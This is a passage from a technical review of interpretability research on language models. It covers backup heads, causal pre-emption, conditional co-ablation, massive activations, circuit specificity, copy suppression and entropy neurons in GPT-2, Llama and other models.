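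Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the range over which the direction's contribution varied, which is good evidence against a sharp switch for these directions, though other smooth curves might fit equally well. The fit needed separate intercepts for true and false statements. With a single intercept, it failed to predict the new doses in Mistral.

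This framework also suggests why ordinary ablations give such noisy results. The same ablation can reverse a neuron's signal on one prompt and strengthen it on another. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. The midpoint is 2, and mean ablation sets the neuron to about 2 on both, a dose of about 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0. On the true statement, that is a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and takes the neuron past its value for the false statement. On the false statement, it is a dose of +2, which doubles the neuron's evidence for "false".

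Ahmad and colleagues also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation. They say it explains at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the methods differ. Rushing and Nanda took the replacement from unrelated text and expressed the effect as a share of a head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues swapped a neuron's value between two nearly identical statements, which may not shrink the residual stream at all.

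It is uncertain how far the account extends, because the main experiments cover one task and measure a single answer token. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for other components. They also tested GPT-2 small on IOI, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the equation, all seven with negative slopes.

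But a negative slope doesn't necessarily mean that a head opposes the right answer in the intact model. If B responds in proportion to A's signal, its line is $1.5 - 1.5\lambda$, which slopes downward even though B contributes 0 when A is intact. So the same equation covers both a dormant backup and a component that works against the answer, although the name "counterweight" suggests only the second. Telling them apart requires the intercept.

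An ablation doesn't change the weights of later components, so every response to it, even a switch-like one, was in some sense already built in. Ahmad and colleagues add evidence that the response is gradual, at least on their task, and that many of the components involved are already active before the ablation.

### Two people throw rocks at a bottle

Philosophers of causation have a standard example with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it wasn't necessary for the bottle to break.

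This is called pre-emption, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compare Suzy to the name movers and Billy to the backups. Suzy's rock broke the bottle, but the bottle would have broken even without her throw. The direct effect measures the first kind of fact and an ablation tests the second, so their results don't contradict each other.

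An ablation tests for what the philosopher David Lewis called causal dependence: an event depends on a cause if it would occur with the cause and would not occur without it (Mueller, 2024, *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*). Suzy's throw fails the second condition, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this theory without accounting for its known problems, and so systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect. If both rocks hit at once, the breaking depends on neither throw. Likewise, if two components are each sufficient for an effect, removing one at a time would miss both.

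Lewis knew that dependence was too strict a requirement for causation, so he allowed one event to cause another through a chain in which each event depends on the one before. But this can count too many things as causes. In Mueller's example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Erasure is similar. A head writes something, a later neuron cancels it, and the output is the same as if neither had acted. Each step can depend on the one before even though the head makes no difference to the answer.

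### Holding the backups fixed

One remedy is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw makes a difference.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues do the same to a network by holding some of the later heads at their normal values. They call these heads "witnesses", a term from the philosophical literature on such cases. Replacing the name movers reduces performance more than replacing the backups (1.16 against 0.60, averaged over random choices of witnesses), which matches the common-sense verdict about Suzy.

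The choice of witnesses determines what this measures. With no witnesses, the result is the total effect. Holding every later component and the normalisation at their normal values would leave only the direct effect. The averaged figure is between the two. Holding a later head also blocks everything else it does with the component's output, including steps that the normal computation needs. This matters little for name movers, which mostly write straight to the output, but it could badly understate the importance of a head like S in the invented network, whose whole effect passes through other heads.

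The same preprint reports that witnesses don't always help a search for circuits. Holding all the eligible later heads fixed lowered the necessity and sufficiency scores of its own search method on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B it also lowered both scores, though it made the circuits more specific to their task. One likely reason is that the search prevents later heads from compensating, while the final tests let the rest of the model adjust. Such a search tends to find components that contribute a lot, but removing them doesn't always do lasting damage.

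### Looking for backups after the removal

Gong and colleagues took the opposite approach and let the backups respond, so that they could find them. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set $S$ of components that the researcher already knows about, such as the three name movers. It ablates each remaining head $u$ twice, once with $S$ intact and once with $S$ removed, and scores the head by how much its effect grows:

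$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u \mid S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from ablating $u$ in the intact model, and $\delta z_{u \mid S}$ is the change from ablating $u$ when $S$ is already ablated. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, giving more weight to tokens with higher probability under the intact model. It covers the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't require a labeled correct answer.

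If we first remove A from the invented network, the effect of removing B grows from 0 to 1.5, so B gets a positive score. The effect of removing the source S shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so S gets a negative score, although it is far more important than B in the intact network. Removing B and removing S have the same effect once A is gone, so we have to subtract the intact effect to tell them apart.

Gong and colleagues prove that the growth in $\delta z$ equals the sum of all the interactions between the head and the removed set. If the removed set is three name movers, the sum includes three interactions with a single name mover, three with a pair, and one with all three. The method finds this total without measuring each interaction separately. It takes 284 evaluations of the prompt set to cover GPT-2 small's 141 remaining heads.

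They tested how well the score identifies the eight documented backups. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head:

| Information used | Best score |
|---|---|
| Intact model only | 0.665 |
| Name movers removed, same measure of effect size | 0.758 |
| Name movers removed, gradient-based | 0.767 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

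Comparing the two states accounts for most of the improvement, but the ranking is still far from perfect at the top, where a researcher would look first. On a measure that emphasises the top of the list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.557 out of 1, compared with 0.098 for the best method that used only the intact model.

Removing important heads isn't enough to expose the backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, how much their removal damaged the task, and how far it shifted the output. Conditioning on the removal of these sets gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

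Using the documented backups as the right answer is somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers and looking for heads with a sizeable direct effect, so a method that also removes the name movers has an advantage. Gong and colleagues report that a score close to the original procedure reaches 0.971, higher than their own score, but it requires knowing the two names in advance.

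The stronger evidence comes from a test that doesn't use the labels. After removing the name movers, they held eight heads at their intact values to measure how much of the repair depended on them. Holding the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The drop was 0.90 for the eight heads ranked highest by conditional co-ablation, and it averaged 0.27 for eight random heads, with a wide spread. So the documented list may leave out some heads that do the repair.

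The 0.57 is also only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backup heads' direct effects. When these heads can't respond, other components may partly compensate for them.

Results outside this circuit are weaker. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads in IOI and in repeated text, the score agreed in direction with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit for repeated text always worked better than adding random heads, but it beat adding the next-best induction heads in only five. The method also needs a starting set, so it can't find a backup for a component that nobody has identified.

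### Do the backups really back anything up?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how each backup's effect changes when the name movers are ablated, and their results don't support calling all of them backups. Wang and colleagues had found that four of the eight backups behave much like name movers. These four also have a negative interaction (INT), meaning that each matters less when the rest of the model runs on the normal prompt. Ablating the name movers should make their backups matter more, but it made almost no difference for three of these four.

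| Head | Loss when replaced, name movers intact | Loss when replaced, name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | not given | not given | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | not given | not given | +0.07 |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | about the same in both | about the same in both | at most 0.02 either way |

The negative interaction of heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 must therefore come from something other than the name movers. A researcher who saw only the negative interaction could easily conclude that these heads and the name movers are substitutes.

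The way Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads helps explain the result. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a head qualified if its direct effect exceeded a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed. The effect didn't have to have grown, so a head that copies names all the time would qualify.

Head 9.0 can't respond to the removal of the three name movers. It runs in parallel with 9.9 and 9.6, which are in the same layer, and before 10.0, so its output is the same whether or not they are present. It may well help keep the logit difference up after their removal, but only by doing what it already did.

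This is compatible with the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 that Gong and colleagues found, because their figure is a total for all eight heads. Their figure also measures direct effects, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the loss from replacing each head while later components could react. But the finding suggests that the rise comes mainly from a few of the eight heads. Head 11.2 changes the most. It works against the right name in the intact model and supports it once the name movers are gone, so it resembles the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe. Head 10.2 is much closer to a dormant backup, since its effect is near zero until the name movers are gone.

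## Why can a component be necessary when its role is unclear?

Some components matter a great deal while adding almost nothing directly to the output. For example, McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of the Chinchilla model have large total effects but almost no direct effect. These measurements show that later layers depend on what the early layers write, but not what those later layers use it for.

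At least four situations can produce a large loss without an obvious role:

- The component supplies something that every later component needs, whatever the task.
- It does several jobs at once, and the loss mixes them together.
- Many units share one job, so no single unit has a job that we could describe.
- The ablation puts the model in a state it never meets in normal use, and the damage comes from that state.

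### The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small

When Wang and colleagues knocked out the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small, the logit difference on IOI changed sign, so the model preferred "John". Someone who looked only at this task might think the layer does something special with names.

*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in the same model, proposes a more general role for the layer. It suggests that the layer helps turn the current token's embedding into an "effective embedding", which later components rely on instead of the original.

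GPT-2 small plausibly needs to transform a token's embedding before using it to predict the next token, because it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If an embedding went straight to the output, the score for token $t$ after token $s$ would be roughly $w_s \cdot w_t$, which is also the score for $s$ after $t$. But the two scores should often differ, since "of" follows "because" much more often than "because" follows "of".

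The main evidence comes from deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer. Across 3,000 documents, the average prediction loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later components could then get information about which token is at a position only from what the first layer's attention heads and MLP wrote there, and that was evidently enough. This would explain the large effect on IOI, because the later heads need information about which names are in the sentence.

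The deletion doesn't separate the MLP layer from the attention heads beside it, since the outputs of both remain in the stream. It also doesn't explain why the logit difference became negative. If the ablation had only removed information about the names, the difference should have been close to zero. Perhaps the original embeddings, which the ablation leaves in place, still push the output towards the name that occurs twice.

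The other eleven MLP layers may share a job, with each doing a little of it and the rest compensating if one is lost. Knocking out any one of them had little effect, but knocking out all eleven brought the logit difference down to −1.1, about as bad as losing the first layer. But a network without eleven of its twelve MLP layers is also in a very abnormal state, and would probably fail at many tasks besides IOI. Repeating the ablation on an unrelated task would help to separate these explanations.

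### Massive activations

A component can be as small as a single number in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few such numbers are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B the largest is about 2,600, while the median size is 0.2. A typical input has four of these massive activations, in the same two coordinates at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

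Sun, Chen and colleagues changed these values once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the model continue as usual. The table gives the model's perplexity on WikiText (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
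|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm. The unusually large values are therefore among the most necessary in the model when judged by zero ablation, but not necessary at all when judged by mean ablation. Both results are correct, because the model depends on these values being present even though they carry almost no information about the prompt.

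Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as bias terms, constants that the model adds whatever the input. They also found that these constants affect later layers, where attention concentrates on the tokens that hold them. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks, because they attract attention regardless of what they mean.

A later preprint by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traces how the values arise. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP layer computes approximately

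$$\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

for each of the affected coordinates, where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $\lambda$ is very large. Only a few tokens line up with $s$, and for those the output is enormous. The layers in between add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, so the massive activations persist until a layer near the end cancels them.

Normalisation then makes the tokens that hold them look almost the same. Suppose the stream is (1000, 1) at one token and (1000, 2) at another. Dividing each vector by its length gives about (1, 0.001) and (1, 0.002), so later layers receive nearly the same input. But if we set the 1000 to zero, both vectors normalise to (0, 1), and the second coordinate is 500 to 1000 times larger than what later layers normally receive from these tokens.

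This is an example of an ablation that puts the model in an unfamiliar state. Removing the constant also creates that state, so no single figure can separate the loss due to the missing constant from the loss due to the unfamiliar state.

Training new models gives a better test of the proposed role. If massive activations supply a bias, a model that has another source of bias shouldn't need them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes models with learnable key biases, extra keys that a head can attend to but that belong to no token. These models had no massive activations, and their attention sinks moved from the first token to the biases. They performed about as well as ordinary models. Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise found that explicit biases in the attention layers removed the need for massive activations.

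Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the architecture and training to suppress massive activations and attention sinks separately, and language modelling did not get worse. So LLaMA2-7B needs its four massive activations because of how it was designed and trained, not because predicting text requires them.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), another preprint, reports that removing attention sinks completely always hurt performance, but moderately weakening them improved it.

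### Six tasks, six circuits

Massive activations are an extreme case, but ordinary circuits may also consist largely of components that the model needs for everything it does. Li and Subramani tested this on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B.

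For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP layer with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept on at least half of its prompts. They then set each circuit's outputs to zero on 200 new prompts.

The circuits were consistent across prompts. Under EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. Ablating the circuits did more damage than ablating matched random sets, except on Boolean logic. Most of these circuits would meet the usual standards of necessity.

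Li and Subramani then ablated each circuit on all the other tasks. Writing $\Delta_A^B$ for the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, they define the specificity gap as

$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that a task suffers as much from losing another task's circuit as from losing its own. The averages, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

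| Circuit made of | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Single MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

At the level of heads and MLP layers, then, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own. The two gaps were 1.6 and 6.9 points under mean ablation, so the result isn't limited to setting outputs to zero. The RelP average combines gaps of about 13 points in both Gemma models with gaps between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three.

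The gaps are small because the circuits are largely the same. Under EAP-IG, two tasks' circuits shared 56% of the components found in either. The circuits that the two attribution methods produced for the same task shared only 23%, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

Some of this overlap follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers, and a 10% circuit contains 24 components, nearly all of which were MLP layers when EAP-IG chose them. Two circuits that each contained 24 of the 26 MLP layers would share at least 22, however different the tasks were. For the Gemma models, the near-zero EAP-IG gap is therefore evidence of little more than MLP layers ranking highly on every task. When circuits contained only 1% of the components, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models.

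The neuron results suggest that many shared MLP layers have several roles. Two tasks can depend on the same layer but use different neurons in it, and the neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. A researcher who ablates the whole layer would find it necessary for all six tasks but would not find one role that it plays in all of them. Li and Subramani point out that unrelated features may also share a component, because networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

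Using smaller units doesn't solve the problem, though. Under EAP-IG, a median of only 3.9% of a prompt's neurons belonged to the task's circuit. Different prompts for the same task mostly use different neurons, as we would expect if the task is spread across many units. Ablating the IOI neurons didn't lower IOI accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

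### What all the circuits had in common

In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits: 14 of the model's 28 MLP layers and three attention heads. Li and Subramani ran 16 prompts from each task and recorded where the three heads attended from the final position.

| Head | Attention to the start-of-text token | Attention to the body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
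| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

Head 4.10 appears to use the start-of-text token as an attention sink. Head 15.18 attends to whatever the task is about, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI. In the multiple-choice tasks, head 9.21 attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of the model's heads do.

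These are reasonable first guesses at general roles, but attention shows only where a head reads from. Li and Subramani call the evidence preliminary and leave the 14 MLP layers for later work. Most of the shared components are therefore necessary for several tasks but have no known role in any of them.

Li and Subramani also looked for components that only one task needs. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components common to both circuits from those in only one, and ablated each group. This time they counted a component as part of a circuit only if it was selected on every prompt. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components that belonged to only one circuit usually harmed the other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task.

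The only clear success was on addition, where ablating the components found only in that task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Whole heads and MLP layers can therefore be fairly specific to a task, but this method rarely found any that were. Li and Subramani suspect that the other components found in only one circuit are either noise from the attribution method or components that help with a task but can't support it alone.

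### Needed for this task or for everything?

The matched random ablation controls for how much of the model the researcher removed. It can't identify general-purpose components, because removing them also does more damage than removing a random set. The first MLP layer of GPT-2 small would easily pass this test on almost any task.

That requires testing other tasks. *The Neuroscience Lens*, a project page on standards for circuit research, recommends a test from neuropsychology called double dissociation. Ablating circuit A should harm task X but not task Y, and ablating circuit B should harm Y but not X. The second ablation is needed because Y might be an easy task that survives most ablations. With more tasks, the results form a grid with a row for each circuit and a column for each task. A row of large losses suggests that the circuit is made of general-purpose parts. Li and Subramani's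 experiment fills in a six-by-six grid.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues reduce each row to a single number. Their "net" score takes the kill score on the circuit's own task and subtracts the average damage to the other tasks:

$$\text{Net} = \min(1, \text{Kill}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \max(0, \text{Kill}_j)$$

$\mathcal{T}$ is the set of other tasks. The cap at 1 means a circuit gets no credit for doing more damage than patching every candidate. The floor at 0 prevents an improvement on one task from hiding harm to another.

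Suppose one circuit has a kill of 0.9 on its own task and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on three others. Its net score is 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. A second circuit has a kill of 0.6 on its own task and 0.1 on each of the others, so its net score is 0.5. The first looks better if we measure necessity alone, although removing it damages the other tasks more, on average, than its own.

A similar pattern appeared in Qwen3-1.7B across five tasks, including IOI, addition and subject-verb agreement. Circuits from one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four tasks but had negative net scores for three. The same heads kept appearing near the top of its rankings, with an average overlap between tasks of 0.28, compared with 0.12 when Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ranked heads by their exact noising effect.

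A correctly identified circuit can still get a low net score, because the score depends on which tasks the researcher chose for comparison. One of the five tasks was continuing repeated text, which relies on induction heads. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small also contains induction heads, so a correct description of it could lose points for harming performance on that task.

Net can also miss general support, because it patches in values from a contrasting prompt and so leaves in place anything that both prompts share. Massive activations are nearly the same on every prompt, so patching them should do almost no harm to any task, and their Net score would be about 0 on every task. Zero ablation would reveal their effect, but it would also put the model in an unfamiliar state.

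### Is general support a role?

Li and Subramani themselves raise the possibility that there is nothing wrong with a circuit full of general-purpose parts. Training may favour parts that the model can reuse for many behaviours, and reuse may help it generalise. On that view, supporting many tasks is a role, and the shared components deserve study in their own right.

But a component's role has to let us predict something. If we say that it "supports everything", we can predict only that removing it will harm performance everywhere, which we would expect from any ablation that breaks the model. We can test the claim once we specify what the component supplies.

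Massive activations pass this test well. If they supply a constant, replacing them with their average should do no harm, and a model with another source of bias shouldn't develop them. Both predictions held. The evidence for the proposed role of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small is good but less complete. If the proposal is right, the model should be able to do without the original embedding after that layer, and it can. A harder test would be to replace the layer's output with one computed from the current token alone and check whether the model still works on a range of tasks. Li and Subramani suggest that the 14 shared MLP layers in Llama 3.2 3B store facts, re-encode tokens or adjust information about position, but these are still guesses.

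A component may have a well-supported general role without having a role in the circuit under study. *The Neuroscience Lens* gives the example of a factory, where cutting the power line stops production even though the power line isn't part of any particular manufacturing process. To distinguish the parts of a process from things it only depends on, *The Neuroscience Lens* adopts a standard from the philosopher Carl Craver, under which changing a part should change the behaviour and changing the behaviour should change the part.

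For a language model, the second half could mean fine-tuning it until it can no longer do IOI, then checking whether the name movers still copy names. Massive activations would probably survive such training, because the model needs them for all other text. *The Neuroscience Lens* notes that researchers rarely run this kind of experiment. Even if the name movers still copied names, they might have contributed to the original behaviour, because fine-tuning could leave them unchanged and train a later layer to block their output.

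## Why can a component have a clear role and add little to the output on average?

Some components have a role that researchers can describe, yet their average contribution to the output is close to zero. This can happen because the component works only through other components, helps on some inputs and hurts on others, rarely acts, or rescales the whole output instead of adding to particular scores.

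### Heads that work through other heads

The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit affect the answer through the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's denoising effect (PIE) and noising effect (NIE), using the three-name sentences as the contrast.

| Head | Role | PIE | NIE | NIE rank of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
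| 5.5 | induction | +0.020 | +1.082 | 2 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | 5 |
| 4.11 | previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | 7 |
| 6.9 | induction | +0.001 | +0.443 | 8 |
| 5.9 | induction | +0.006 | +0.380 | 9 |
| 0.1 | duplicate-token | −0.142 | +0.181 | 14 |
| 0.10 | duplicate-token | −0.012 | +0.172 | 16 |
| 5.8 | induction | +0.001 | +0.106 | 22 |
| 2.2 | previous-token | −0.008 | +0.059 | 26 |

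All nine heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by PIE, at rank 19. The S-inhibition head 8.6 ranks first of all 144 heads by NIE, at +1.214, but 133rd by PIE, at −0.021.

The contrasting prompts explain the gap. Suppose the contrasting sentence is "Alice and Bob went to the store; Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the mechanism for detecting repeats has nothing to work on. Restoring one head's normal value doesn't bring the rest of the mechanism back:

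- A previous-token head's normal value marks the token after "Bob" as the one that follows "John". An induction head would use that mark if it were looking for an earlier "John", but the current name is "Carol".
- A duplicate-token head's normal value does signal a repeat and where the name first occurred. The S-inhibition heads may then steer the name movers away from that position. But this only moves them from "Bob" to "Alice", and the score compares "Mary" with "John".

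These steps follow from the heads' published roles, and one could test them with a different contrasting sentence that keeps Mary and John but makes Carol the giver. Restoring a duplicate-token head could shift the name movers from "John" to "Mary", so its PIE should rise. A previous-token head's PIE should be exactly zero, because the two sentences are identical up to the point where it acts.

In a normal run, the later heads can use the signal, so replacing one early head causes a large loss. But this loss doesn't measure the head's share of the output. The NIEs of the nine early heads add up to 3.42, and those of the four S-inhibition heads to 3.67. The total, 7.09, is almost twice the 3.68 that the model loses when all 144 heads get their values from the contrasting sentence. Much of the same information passes through both groups, so adding up the losses counts it twice.

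### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 has a large effect, but the direction of the effect depends on the context. On IOI it lowers the right answer's score more than any other head does, which is why Wang and colleagues called it a negative name mover. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues argue that this is one instance of a job the head does on all kinds of text:

1. Earlier components predict that the next token will repeat one that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
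2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted token.
3. The head lowers that token's score, which leaves more probability for other tokens, such as "war".

The head therefore has to read what the model is currently predicting and match it against the earlier tokens. McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test the reading and the writing separately.

To test what the head writes, they used its weights to calculate how attending to each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, would change the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". On ordinary web text, when the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases.

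To test what the head attends to, McDougall and colleagues gave it a query representing a confident prediction of one token and compared that query with a key for every token in the vocabulary. The predicted token got the highest attention score 95.72% of the time. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might just attend to tokens that resemble the current one. To check, they built the query from the current token instead of a prediction, and the match was much weaker.

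They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the attended token's own score. They replaced the rest with averages and calculated

$$\text{explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

where $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ). In the denominator, the head's whole direct effect is at its average. By this measure, copy suppression explains 76.9% of what the head does, and 88.1% on the one per cent of predictions where ablating the head matters most.

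The figure is 76.9% when measured by KL divergence, but 45% when measured by the absolute change in prediction loss. The test is also fairly lenient. Many other heads in the last three layers score above 50% on KL divergence, though none as high as head 10.7, so a head can do fairly well without being a copy-suppression head.

McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test of what the head reads. They recalculated its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, and just 25% of the effect remained. This rose to 61% when they included related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and fitted two extra parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The evidence for what the head writes is therefore stronger than the evidence for what it reads.

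Still, the role carries over to an artificial task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of random tokens. Induction heads raise the score of the correct continuation, and head 10.7 lowers it more than any other head in the model does.

### When a head changes sides

If head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are predicting "Mary", it should suppress "Mary" less when they stop. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative name movers with values from a three-name sentence. The two negative heads then attended almost equally to "Mary" and "John", with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

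Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the head's effect on the logit difference depends on other heads:

| State of the model | NIE of head 10.7 |
|---|---|
| Intact | −1.25 |
| Without S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.62 |
| Without the three name movers | +0.27 |

A negative value means that the head hurts the prediction. Head 8.6 helps direct the name movers' attention to "Mary". Without it, the prediction is weaker and there is less to suppress, so the harm halves. The NIE of head 11.10 also halves, from −0.83 to −0.41.

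Without the name movers, head 10.7 helps with the task. Copy suppression explains why the head stops doing harm, but less clearly why it becomes useful. If the head attended equally to both names, it would lower both scores and leave the difference between them about the same. Perhaps the remaining components favour "John" at that stage of the network, and the head suppresses "John" instead.

The change also explains some of the self-repair on this task. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise in later heads' direct effects because they suppressed "Mary" less, not because they took over the name movers' function.

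Head 11.2's effect also reverses when the name movers are ablated, although the head seems to have a different role. In the intact model, it attends to the first "John" and raises that name's score. Its interaction term (INT) is only +0.002, so its effect is almost the same whether the rest of the model reads the normal prompt or the contrasting one. INT doesn't capture the reversal because it compares only those two states, and ablating just the name movers creates a third.

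A head's effect often changes sign on ordinary text too. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small improves predictions on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it worsens almost as many as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 harm most predictions, even though their average effect is beneficial.

### Rare effects and averages

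An average can hide a rare effect as easily as it hides one that changes sign. Here are three invented heads with the same average effect on the logit difference:

| Head | Effect | Mean | Mean size, ignoring sign | Share of prompts where the size exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +0.03 on every prompt | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0% |
| Rare | +3 on one prompt in 100, otherwise 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1% |
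| Two-sided | +1.03 on half the prompts, −0.97 on the rest | 0.03 | 1.00 | 100% |

A researcher who ranks heads by their mean effect can't tell these apart. Averaging the absolute effects separates out the two-sided head, but the rare and steady heads still have the same average. To distinguish those two, the researcher has to report how often each head has a sizeable effect and how large that effect is on average, such as "1% of prompts, average effect +3" for the rare head.

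A small sample of prompts can also miss the rare head's activity entirely. If the head activates on 1% of prompts, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none of 100 randomly drawn prompts activates it. It takes about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

McDougall and colleagues found that half of head 10.7's reduction in loss came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. If the mean reduction is $m$, the head reduces loss by an average of $10m$ on those predictions and about $0.5m$ on the others, so the mean describes neither group well.

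It isn't enough to select the inputs with the largest effects and report the average there, because any component will look important on inputs chosen that way. The role has to say which inputs should matter. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the top 5% and checked three conditions:

- The model's ten most likely next tokens, just before head 10.7, included one already in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
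- It was also one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled cases. This fits the proposed role, but it would be stronger evidence if we also knew how often they hold for predictions chosen at random. An even better test would be to choose new text by the first condition alone and then measure whether the head has a larger effect there.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

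Some neurons affect the output without changing any particular token's score much. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies a group called entropy neurons in the last MLP layer of several models. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, so high entropy means low confidence.

Entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, like the confidence neurons in GPT-2 medium, act through the final normalisation. The unembedding matrix converts the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no influence on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number. The logits move closer together, and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its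 top answer.

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the favourite leads by 4 logits. Its probability is 98.2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the number that normalisation divides by, the lead shrinks to 2 and the probability to 88.1%. The loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right token's probability, changes as follows:

| | Loss without the neuron | Loss with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
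| The favourite is right | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| The favourite is wrong | 4.02 | 2.13 |

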